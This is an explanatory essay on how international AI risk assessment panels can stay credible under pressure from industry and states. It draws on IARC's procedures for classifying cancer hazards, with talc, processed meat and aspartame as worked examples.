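# Keeping an international AI risk assessment body credible under industry and state pressure

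## What is an AI risk assessment body, and what makes one credible?

An AI risk assessment body is a group of experts who assess the evidence on the dangers of artificial intelligence but make no rules. Governments set up three between 2023 and 2026: the International AI Safety Report, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), and the panel of independent experts that advises on the European Union's AI Act (the EU Scientific Panel). Ministers and officials who cannot test an AI model themselves need someone to tell them which warnings to take seriously. Companies and states with money or influence at stake have reasons to distort or discredit these experts' findings.

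Cancer researchers have faced the same problem for much longer. Since the 1970s, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has judged whether chemicals, foods, jobs and radiation can cause cancer, often against the wishes of those who sell the products it assesses. IARC's vocabulary is the best place to start.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Bleach is a *hazard* because it can burn a person's eyes and throat. *Exposure* is how much bleach people in the house come into contact with, how often and in what circumstances. *Risk* is how likely and how severe the harm is, given that exposure. Locking the bleach in a cupboard reduces the exposure and therefore the risk, but doesn't change the hazard.

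IARC assesses hazards. The Preamble, its published rules for reviews, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure (IARC, 2019). An "agent" can be a chemical, a virus, a form of radiation or a circumstance such as working as a painter. IARC names a hazard even where the risk looks low in some settings, because a low exposure may reach many people and because the level of exposure is unknown in many populations. A classification therefore conveys how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers to expect.

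Hazard and risk are easy to confuse. IARC itself changed "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to "identification of carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its series only in 2019. In June 2024 it was still explaining the difference to the public, in an infographic that used tobacco smoking as the example (IARC, 2024).

### Judging evidence and making rules

Once a hazard has been identified, someone still has to estimate the risk at the exposures people really have, and someone has to decide what to do about it. IARC (2025) leaves both tasks to other national and international bodies. The decision involves matters that cancer studies can't settle, such as what a restriction would cost, what people would use instead, and what else a country needs to spend its money on. IARC says it makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation because national priorities vary, but the Preamble also states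 that identifying a hazard should trigger some action to protect public health.

The World Health Assembly created the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in May 1965, after a French initiative. The founding members were West Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and IARC's *Membership* now lists 30 countries. IARC soon received requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1970 an advisory committee recommended that experts compile a compendium, and in 1971 IARC's Governing Council asked for what became the Monographs, reviews that each end by classifying the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer. Outside scientists, whom IARC screens for conflicts of interest, write each Monograph, and only they decide the classification.

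IARC cannot ban or restrict anything, but legislators have attached consequences to its findings. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer. According to *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, a guide from OEHHA, the state agency in charge, the list must include the chemicals that IARC identifies as causing cancer in humans or laboratory animals. Schachtman (2026) complains that the reference manual on science for US judges describes IARC's Monographs as generally recognised by federal courts as "authoritative". Schachtman thinks the manual is wrong about the courts, but judges who consult it will still read that description.

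A finding without legal force can still have legal consequences, as the case of the weedkiller glyphosate shows. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015, although the US Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly concluded since 1991 that it was not likely to cause cancer. According to the law firm Dechert, IARC's classification triggered lawsuits against Monsanto, which makes the glyphosate product Roundup. CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks* reports that the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two in June 2026 that federal law bars claims in state courts over the missing cancer warning on Roundup's label.

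### The three AI bodies

The International AI Safety Report, the oldest of the three, dates back to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

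More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, advised Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) on the second edition. The writing team had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. If experts still disagree after trying to reach consensus, the rules allow the report to note the dissent. The second edition covers less ground than the first. It keeps to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly to complement the UN AI Panel. Britain remains closely tied to the project. Its AI Security Institute supplies a large part of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright.

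The UN AI Panel has a broader mandate and a firmer legal basis. Member states adopted its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (A/RES/79/325), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel's forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest.

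The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. A UN secretariat supports the members but does not direct their scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so an attack on his reputation would affect two of the three bodies.

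The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first work, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' appointment. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The Panel wrote it for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The same resolution created both the Panel and the Dialogue, which is an annual UN meeting. The Panel's first full report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

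The EU Scientific Panel is much closer to enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's 60 experts received two-year appointments on 1 June 2026 and will advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models and systemic risks. The panel is international only within its region, since at least 80% of its members must come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area.

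*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the law, describes powers that neither of the other bodies has. By simple majority, the experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. The panel is still an assessment body because it writes no rules, but its alert can lead to legal obligations for a developer within a single procedure, whereas IARC's findings affect the law only when another authority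 acts on them.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied systems that link research to decisions, including water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, they concluded that information needs three properties before it influences anyone. It has *credibility* if its audience believes that it meets scientific standards. It has *legitimacy* if the audience believes that the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the audience's concerns. It has *relevance* (salience in the paper) if it bears on a decision that the audience faces and arrives in time. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), became a common reference for students of scientific advice. *Scientific Advisory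 Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the scheme to the committees of the WHO, IARC's parent body.

All three properties depend on the audience. The US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may rate the same document differently. Most people cannot check the science, so they judge credibility from the procedure, the names of the experts and the record of the organisation. This makes an assessment body vulnerable, because an opponent who cannot refute a finding can still discredit it by making the procedure look rigged or the experts look corrupt. Cash and colleagues add that people who dislike an assessment's implications play up uncertainty and scientific disagreement to the same end.

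Strength in two of the properties does not make up for failure in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the governments it was written for, and those governments largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included so few scientists and perspectives from the developing world.

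Strengthening one property can also weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders start to suspect that politics has shaped the science. If the scientists exclude officials, the suspicion fades, but they may answer questions that nobody in government is asking. Wider membership makes a process fairer but may blur its focus or make it look political. Some measures strengthen several properties at once. The evidence consists of case studies, mostly from farming and the environment. *Volcano alert level systems* counts more than 30. Cash and colleagues argue that there are thresholds below which a body fails, but they don't say where those thresholds lie. The scheme is better at explaining why a body lost its audience than at predicting which bodies will lose theirs.

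The founders of the UN AI Panel had to make these trade-offs. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the Panel with the IPCC, where governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. That gives governments a stake in the result, but it also means that assessments take six to seven years and that approval sessions have become steadily harder. The UN AI Panel reports every year and needs no government's approval, which makes it more relevant and independent. However, it has less time for review, and Oweke notes that its thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Governments also could not agree on detailed principles and left the members to write their own, so the Panel started work without rules of procedure and with almost none of the proxies by which outsiders will judge it.

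### Who has a motive to press

Developers have the most direct interest in what the body finds. In the EU, a finding of systemic risk brings legal duties that cost money, and elsewhere it may bring lawsuits or lost customers. A developer may also welcome a finding of serious risk in a competitor's model. Oweke reports that governments widely agreed the UN AI Panel needed protection from large technology companies, but doubts they achieved it, because four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

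Investors share the developers' interest on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the return depends on freedom to sell what the data centres produce. This motive is inferred from the sums involved, not from any recorded attempt to pressure a panel.

States that host the leading developers stand to gain tax revenue and strategic influence from them, so they have reason to prefer findings that are mild or that fall mainly on foreign firms. States without such companies worry about being denied access to AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in a country with low use may see a warning that justifies tighter control of models or chips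 as a way to keep the country behind. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw links AI safety to fair access to computing power and data.

The two camps clashed when governments negotiated the UN AI Panel. According to Oweke, who spoke for a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts, while the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. This is a participant's account, but Oweke is also blunt about the UN itself, describing agencies that compete for mandates and lobby governments to enlarge their own.

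Campaigners also put pressure on assessment bodies, often in the opposite direction from industry. They gain from the gravest defensible reading of the evidence if they want strict limits on AI, and from the mildest if they oppose regulation. Lawyers can have a stake too. Schachtman coined "tortogenesis" for the way IARC's classifications generate lawsuits, and anyone who profits from those lawsuits has an interest in the classifications. A panel that guarded only against industry would still be exposed to pressure from these other groups.

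### Why IARC, and where the comparison fails

For more than fifty years, IARC has been in the position that the AI bodies are in now. It has no power of its own, its findings can cost companies a great deal, and it depends on states for its existence. None of the AI bodies has a record that long. IARC has also put its rules in writing, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did when a powerful industry objected.

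The main limit of the comparison is that AI systems change too quickly for IARC's pace of review. Glyphosate was the same molecule when IARC classified it in 2015 as when American regulators first registered Roundup in 1974, so four decades of studies could accumulate. About every five years, an advisory group proposes agents for IARC to review, and IARC announces each meeting roughly a year ahead. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

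Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When IARC reassesses a chemical after twenty years, it has new studies of the same substance, but an AI body will usually be looking at a different system. It therefore has to record the version it assessed, the date and which safeguards were switched on, and expect its judgement to become outdated.

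## How does IARC get from published studies to a classification?

IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out every stage of a Monograph, from choosing the agent to publishing the finished volume, and most stages guard against a particular kind of distortion. The review of talc, a mineral used in body powder, went through all of them between 2019 and 2025. Companies were already defending lawsuits over talc when the review began, so the review shows how the rules work under pressure.

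### Choosing what to review

Since 1984, IARC has relied on five-yearly Advisory Groups of scientists from several countries to propose agents for evaluation. Before a group meets, IARC collects nominations from scientists, government agencies and, since 2003, the public. The group considers how people are exposed to each agent and how strongly it is suspected of causing cancer, and explains its reasons in a report. IARC then picks the agents for each volume from the group's list. The 2019 group gave talc high priority because new studies of cancer in humans and of talc's effects on cells had appeared. A newer list covers 2025 to 2029. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that IARC scheduled its first evaluation of cannabis smoking for November 2026.

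The danger at this stage is that outside interests capture the agenda. A manufacturer gains if IARC never reviews its product, and a campaigner or law firm may gain if IARC reviews it soon. Either kind of interference is harder to hide when scientists draw up a list with written reasons, years before most of the meetings. But IARC keeps a good deal of discretion. It selects the Advisory Group's members, decides which recommendations to take up, and may add an agent from outside the list if it sees an urgent need.

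IARC picks agents to which people are exposed and for which there is already some evidence or suspicion of carcinogenicity, according to *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*. Pasqual and colleagues count 135 agents in Group 1 (carcinogenic), 98 in Group 2A (probably carcinogenic) and 329 in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) since 1971. Because IARC picks agents that are already suspected, these totals don't show how common carcinogens are among substances in general.

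### Collecting the studies

About a year before a meeting, IARC publishes a preliminary list of the agents, a Call for Experts and a Call for Data. The Call for Experts closes about eight months before the meeting. The Call for Data stays open until about one month before it, so anyone who knows of a missing study has most of a year to point it out.

IARC's staff scientists (the secretariat) search databases such as PubMed with a librarian's help. They screen the titles and abstracts using exclusion criteria fixed in advance, removing, for example, papers about a different substance and reviews without original data. The Working Group, made up of the outside scientists who write the Monograph, checks this screening, adds studies from its own searches and reads the remaining papers in full. It generally considers only published work, with exceptions for some studies that companies or regulators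 make public.

These rules are meant to keep a group that wants a certain result from leaving out awkward studies without outsiders knowing. IARC publishes its search terms and exclusion criteria, and for talc it also put the record of the searches online, so a critic can rerun a search and ask why a paper is missing.

It is harder to check how much weight the group gives each study it keeps. The Preamble lists what members should consider, such as how well a study measured exposure. But it says that they should not use the list as a formal checklist and that experienced experts must decide how much each flaw matters. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association for US chemical companies, objects in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* that this gives no guidance for judging quality in a way others could reproduce. The talc review gives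 the objection some support.

### Drafts and the meeting

Before the meeting, members of the Working Group draft summaries of the studies. IARC recruits people who have published on the agents because they know the evidence, so some of them assess a literature that includes their own papers. Katie O'Brien, a member of the talc group, led a pooled analysis of genital powder use and ovarian cancer. Another member, Stella Koutros, led a study of 25,460 workers that was central to the verdict on acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical the same group reviewed.

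The Preamble requires that someone unconnected with a study write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it, so that authors do not assess their own work. Two or more members who did not work on a draft usually review it before the meeting, and the finished volume has no individually signed sections. The rule on authors applies only to individual studies, so an author still takes part when the group grades the whole body of evidence that includes the study.

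The talc group had 29 members from 13 countries and met in Lyon from 11 to 18 June 2024. At these meetings, members first work in four subgroups, on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms. The exposure subgroup describes how people come into contact with the agent and checks how well the human studies measured that contact. The other three each propose a grade for their evidence. All the members then meet together, and each subgroup has to defend its draft and any grade it proposed to colleagues from other disciplines. Finally, the chair proposes an overall class.

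People with a stake in the result have the most to gain from contacting members shortly before or during the meeting. IARC therefore bars outsiders and observers from contacting participants beforehand and from lobbying them at any time. It asks participants to report any attempt, and the ban works only if they do. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names so that the public can report interests they failed to declare. Lobbyists could also use the list to find whom to approach, so IARC posts it with a statement discouraging contact.

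### Publication

IARC aims to publish a summary two to four weeks after a meeting and the full volume after about nine months. For talc, it met the first target but missed the second. *Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile* (Stayner, Carreón-Valencia and colleagues, 2024) summarised the result in *The Lancet Oncology* on 5 July 2024, 17 days after the meeting closed. According to IARC's *Talc and Acrylonitrile* (2025), the Monograph on talc went online in June 2025 and the complete volume in September 2025, some 15 months after the meeting.

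For almost a year, the public had only the classification and two journal pages of reasons, while the full argument, which runs to hundreds of pages, was still in preparation. *WHO agency says talc is 'probably' cancer-causing* (2024), a news report from the day after the summary, included an outside expert's warning against treating the classification as a "smoking gun". The summary also named the wrong strain of rat for the main animal study. This error doesn't affect the classification, but critics had little besides the summary to examine that year.

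Under their updated procedure, IARC and its parent organisation, the WHO, agree in advance on when to communicate results.

### Three streams of evidence

The Working Group grades three kinds of evidence separately before it combines them.

Most of the *human evidence* comes from two kinds of study. Cohort studies follow groups of people and compare cancer rates between those with more exposure and those with less. Case–control studies start with people who have cancer and compare their past exposure with that of people who don't. The evidence is *sufficient* if it establishes a causal link, which means the group can be reasonably confident that the result isn't due to chance, bias (a flaw in the design or conduct of a study) or confounding (the effect of some other cause that tends to accompany the exposure). The evidence is *limited* if a causal link is credible but the group cannot rule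 out all three. It is *inadequate* if the studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion, or if there are none.

The group gives a separate grade for each type of cancer. It found sufficient evidence that acrylonitrile causes lung cancer, because the large study of workers showed mortality rising with exposure after the researchers accounted for the main confounders. The same study also showed a rise for bladder cancer, but other studies had imprecise results, so the group graded that evidence as limited.

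A fourth grade, *evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity*, is much harder to reach. It requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no increase in cancer. Because cancers can take more than 20 years to appear, studies with follow-up much shorter than about 30 years cannot count towards it.

*Animal evidence* has the same four grades. It is usually graded sufficient if an agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if tumours increase in both sexes. In exceptional cases, a study of a single sex can be enough if the tumours are sufficiently unusual. Evidence is graded limited if it comes from a single experiment that does not meet these criteria, or if it shows only benign tumours.

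*Mechanistic evidence* concerns how an agent might cause cancer, and the group grades it strong, limited or inadequate. Strong evidence can show any of the following:

- The agent belongs to a class of substances with at least one member already in Group 1 or 2A.
- The agent has some of the ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging genes or causing chronic inflammation. It matters whether the evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or from experimental systems such as laboratory animals.
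- The agent causes tumours in animals by a mechanism that does not operate in humans. This counts against a high classification.

Before 2019, Working Groups based a preliminary classification on the human and animal evidence and used mechanistic findings only to raise or lower it. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended a more integrated evaluation, partly because researchers are doing fewer conventional animal tests and more mechanistic studies. The American Chemistry Council objects that the key characteristics cannot distinguish carcinogens from other substances. The Preamble itself states that non-carcinogens can also cause one of them, oxidative stress.

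### From grades to a class

The Preamble's table for combining the grades is as follows. If the human evidence differs between cancers, the highest grade counts.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Group 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, in exposed humans | Group 1 |
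| Limited | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, in human cells or tissues or in experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, from any source | Group 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Not needed | Strong: agent belongs to a class with members in Group 1 or 2A | Group 2A |
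| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, in experimental systems only; or limited; or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong: key characteristics, from any source | Group 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong: mechanism behind the animal tumours does not operate in humans | Group 2B |
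| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong: mechanism behind the animal tumours does not operate in humans | Group 3 |
| Any other combination | | | Group 3 |

Animal tests alone or key characteristics alone can place an agent no higher than Group 2B. That cap limits the damage if the American Chemistry Council is right about key characteristics. Membership of a suspect class can place an agent higher, in Group 2A, without any animal evidence.

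Once the Working Group has settled the three grades, the table normally determines the class. Anyone who objects to the classification therefore has to dispute a particular grade, and each grade has a written definition. The group may depart from the table in exceptional cases, but it must explain why.

Group 3 means "not classifiable", often because nobody has done enough research to know. Until 2019 IARC also had a Group 4, for agents that were probably not carcinogenic. The Working Group may still add a sentence describing a Group 3 agent as well studied and "without evidence of carcinogenic activity", so the American Chemistry Council is not quite accurate when it complains that without Group 4 IARC can never clear a substance, however strong the evidence. But the sentence is optional, and the agent stays in the same group as substances about which little is known, so a company that has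 paid for decades of reassuring research has some reason to feel unfairly treated.

### How talc reached Group 2A

The Working Group graded the human evidence on talc as limited, the animal evidence as sufficient and the mechanistic evidence as strong. All three grades involved difficult judgements.

Women who used talc-based powder on the genital area had ovarian cancer somewhat more often than women who didn't, and the group thought chance an unlikely explanation. But it could not rule out confounding by asbestos, which is a known cause of ovarian cancer and occurs in some talc deposits. Most older tests of cosmetic talc could not detect asbestos below 0.5%, so some women in the studies may have used contaminated powder. Studies of miners in Austria, France and Italy, where the ore was free of asbestos, avoided this problem but included no women, so they could not show whether talc causes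 ovarian cancer.

The other difficulty was memory, because a woman with ovarian cancer may be more likely than a healthy woman to report that she used talc. That would make talc look more dangerous than it is. The group used 15 sets of data from pooled studies to test how much this could affect the results. Before any correction, the combined relative risk was 1.17, meaning that the risk was 17% higher among users than among non-users. Three members then estimated how often women misreport their use, and the corrected figures were 1.04, 1.06 and 1.12. Across 306 combinations of assumptions, the result ranged from 0.81, which would suggest that users had less cancer, to 1.30. Nobody had checked women's reports of talc use against their actual use, so the corrections rest on expert guesses. They were still enough to show that bias remained a plausible explanation for the higher risk, which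 is all that the definition of limited evidence requires.

The animal grade rested mainly on a single 1993 study by the US National Toxicology Program. Rats of both sexes that inhaled talc developed adrenal tumours, and the females also developed lung tumours. In 2006, an earlier Working Group disregarded the adrenal tumours because stress and lack of oxygen might have contributed to them, and it graded the animal evidence as limited. The 2024 group counted them, partly because they often affected both adrenal glands in the females and partly because inhaled substances rarely cause tumours there, and it graded the evidence as sufficient. The written criteria did not prevent the two groups from drawing different conclusions from largely the same data, which is the kind of variation the American Chemistry Council complains about. The criteria did require the second group to say exactly where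 it disagreed with the first.

The mechanistic evidence was strong in human cells and experimental systems. For example, talc altered the growth of human ovarian cells and caused chronic inflammation in laboratory animals. The evidence of inflammation in exposed people was only suggestive. The group also checked which studies had used talc known to be free of asbestos, and this did not change its conclusion.

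With one or more of these grades changed, the table would have given the following results.

| Change to the actual grades | Class |
|---|---|
| None | Group 2A |
| Human evidence sufficient | Group 1 |
| Mechanistic evidence strong in exposed humans | Group 1 |
| Human evidence inadequate | Group 2A |
| Animal evidence limited | Group 2A |
| Mechanistic evidence limited | Group 2A |
| Animal and mechanistic evidence both limited | Group 2B |
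| Human evidence inadequate, mechanistic evidence limited | Group 2B |
| Human evidence inadequate, animal evidence limited | Group 2B |
| Human evidence inadequate, animal and mechanistic evidence limited | Group 3 |

In its rationale, IARC lists three combinations of evidence on talc and notes that any one of them would have been enough for Group 2A. Overturning the disputed grade for the animal evidence would therefore not have changed the class. But a single upgrade would have moved talc to Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking, if the group had been able to rule out asbestos and faulty memory. In 2006 IARC had put genital use of talc-based powder in Group 2B and other talc without asbestos in Group 3. The new classification replaced both, while talc that contains asbestos remains in Group 1.

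### Consensus, secrecy and outside review

The Working Group tries to reach consensus, which the Preamble defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The chair may poll members if it is unclear whether they agree. If serious differences remain, the classification follows the consensus, and the volume may describe the alternative interpretations, the reasons for them and how much support each had.

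IARC requires broad agreement rather than unanimity, so one stubborn or compromised member can't block a finding, and anyone who wants to distort the outcome has to win over a large part of the group. But the Preamble doesn't say how broad the agreement must be, and it allows the group to record dissent without requiring it. A reader who sees "Group 2A" may be unable to tell whether the members were united or narrowly divided.

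Readers can't find out from the drafts either, because IARC doesn't release them. IARC says early versions would give an incomplete and possibly misleading impression of a consensus that took a week to form. Secrecy probably also lets members change their minds without having an abandoned sentence quoted in court, and keeps lobbyists from getting text they could try to influence during the meeting. But outsiders can't see how a grade changed during the week or who argued for the change, which gives critics room for suspicion.

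The American Chemistry Council wants IARC to open the drafts to public comment and independent peer review before publication, and the IARC Director to ensure that the revisions respond fully to every comment. It points out that IARC mostly refuses to consider studies that haven't been independently peer reviewed, yet won't put its own Monographs through the same review. It adds that the US National Academy of Sciences and Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, use outside reviewers.

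IARC answers that a Monograph is itself a peer review. In its report, the Advisory Group describes several rounds of review: members of the Working Group review each other's drafts before the meeting, the subgroup reviews them again in Lyon, and the plenary goes over the result. The Advisory Group calls this more rigorous than the review of a typical journal article. That may well be true, since few journal articles get a week's scrutiny from about 30 specialists. But it does not address the council's point about independence, because all the reviewers belong to the group whose work is under review, and IARC chose them all.

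The council's two demands deserve different answers. A few outside reviewers without conflicts of interest could catch mistakes the Working Group missed, and IARC's stated reasons are weak grounds for refusing them. Public comment on drafts is riskier, because companies can afford to comment on every page, and answering them all would delay a volume that already comes out late. The proposed role for the Director is even worse, because it would give one official, whose agency depends on states for its money, power over a text that the Working Group alone now controls.

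IARC takes public comments on its rules. Before the 2019 revision, it invited comments from anyone who filled in a declaration of interests and held a webinar with speakers from industry, universities, health agencies and campaign groups. It published the written submissions, which take up almost 200 pages of the Advisory Group's report. Companies could argue about how IARC should weigh evidence in general, but they get no similar chance to comment on the draft classification of their own product.

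## Does naming a hazard without measuring the risk inform people or mislead them?

IARC classifies agents by the strength of the evidence and does not estimate the size of the risk, because exposure varies from place to place and is often unknown. If one factory uses a solvent in sealed equipment and another uses it in open tubs, a risk estimate from the first would badly understate the risk to workers in the second. The finding that the solvent can cause cancer applies to both.

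IARC also bars Working Groups from extrapolating beyond their data, for example from rats to people or from heavily exposed workers to lightly exposed consumers. The groups may estimate how risk rises with exposure within the range the studies cover. A Monograph can therefore include figures on the size of a risk, but the hazard classification does not reflect them.

IARC replaced "risks" with "hazards" in the title of its series in 2019, after the first of the two classifications below and before the second.

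### Processed meat

On 26 October 2015, IARC announced that it had put processed meat, such as ham, sausages and hot dogs, in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. A Working Group of 22 scientists from 10 countries had reviewed more than 800 studies and concluded that eating processed meat causes colorectal cancer. In *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A page dated the same day, WHO warned that being in the same group "does NOT mean that they are all equally dangerous".

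WHO cited an analysis of ten studies, which estimated that each 50 g of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. This is a relative increase, so the added risk to a person depends on how common the cancer already is, a figure WHO did not give. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get colorectal cancer during their lives, a plausible level for a rich country. An 18% increase would add nine cases, making 59 per 1,000 among people who eat 50 g every day. If only 20 in 1,000 would get the disease anyway, the same increase would add fewer than four.

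Smoking makes lung cancer about 20 times as likely, according to *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, a guide from The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers would get lung cancer, about 200 in 1,000 smokers would.

| | Processed meat, 50 g a day | Tobacco smoking |
|---|---|---|
| IARC class | Group 1 | Group 1 |
| Effect on risk | Colorectal cancer up by about 18% | Lung cancer about 20 times as likely |
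| Lifetime cases per 1,000 unexposed people (assumed) | 50 | 10 |
| Lifetime cases per 1,000 exposed people | 59 | 200 |
| Extra cases per 1,000 | 9 | 190 |
| Estimated cancer deaths a year worldwide | 34,000 | About 1 million |

The death figures are estimates that WHO took from the Global Burden of Disease Project, an academic research group, and the figure for meat refers to diets high in processed meat. Tobacco causes about 29 times as many cancer deaths as processed meat. Alcohol, at 600,000 cancer deaths a year, and air pollution, at more than 200,000, also cause far more than processed meat does.

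Red meat shows even more clearly that the class does not indicate the size of the danger. IARC put it one step below processed meat, in Group 2A, because the Working Group could not rule out other explanations for the link with colorectal cancer. If red meat does cause cancer, the same project estimates that diets high in it could account for 50,000 deaths a year, more than processed meat. A reader who took the classes as a ranking of dangers would then wrongly think processed meat was the larger one.

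Nine extra cases per 1,000 people may not persuade someone to give up bacon, but if ten million people ate 50 g of it a day, the same assumptions would give 90,000 extra cases over their lifetimes. IARC's advisers expected any increase in risk from meat to be small, but they made it a high priority in 2014 because many people eat meat and consumption was rising in poorer countries.

The public reaction was less measured, and Medical Xpress (2015) reported "shockwaves". Australia's agriculture minister called the report "a farce", and the North American Meat Institute, a trade association, said that IARC had "tortured the data to ensure a specific outcome". The same news report gave figures for deaths from meat, tobacco, alcohol and air pollution, so journalists could have put the classification in proportion from the first week. WHO could not tell people how much meat was safe to eat, because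 the data did not show whether a safe level exists.

### Aspartame

Eight years later, in July 2023, IARC announced its classification of aspartame together with a risk assessment. Manufacturers have put this artificial sweetener in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt and many other products since the 1980s. IARC put it in Group 2B. On the same day, the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept aspartame's acceptable daily intake at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. JECFA considers it safe to consume that much every day.

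The joint press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), expressed the limit in cans of diet drink. A 70 kg adult may have 70 × 40 = 2,800 mg of aspartame a day. At 200 to 300 mg a can, that is nine to 14 cans, if the person gets no aspartame from anything else. For a 20 kg child, the same sum gives 800 mg, or about three to four cans. Neither figure could be worked out from the Group 2B classification, which is the same whether a person drinks one can a year or ten a day.

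The usual explanation of the two results, that IARC assessed the hazard and JECFA the risk, is correct but incomplete, because JECFA also judged whether aspartame causes cancer. IARC found "limited" evidence in humans, for a type of liver cancer, and limited evidence from animals and mechanisms. JECFA found the evidence of a link in humans "not convincing". The two verdicts are compatible, since IARC uses "limited" for a link that is credible but unproven, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether the experts disagreed.

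IARC and JECFA had planned their aspartame reviews together. According to *Aspartame JEFCA and IARC assessments*, a notice from Ireland's food safety regulator, their secretariats worked closely together, and the order of the two reviews allowed a comprehensive evaluation.

News outlets gave different prominence to the cancer classification and the unchanged consumption advice. Food Manufacture's *WHO says no change to aspartame guidance following cancer concerns* (2023) put only the unchanged advice in its headline. New Food (2023) opened with the news that WHO had "confirmed" that aspartame was "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and gave the daily limit further down. Two general news outlets put both findings in the headline: ABC News, with Wetsman's *Aspartame listed as 'possible carcinogen,' regulators still consider it safe in moderation* (2023), and The Nation Thailand, with *WHO cancer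 arm deems aspartame 'possible carcinogen,' consumption limits unchanged* (2023). The Nation also explained in its second paragraph that one panel looks for potential hazards and the other works out the real-life risk. The full headline of *Sweet relief?*, in the trade publication Nutrition Insight, said that the industry welcomed the result but described consumers as "left confused".

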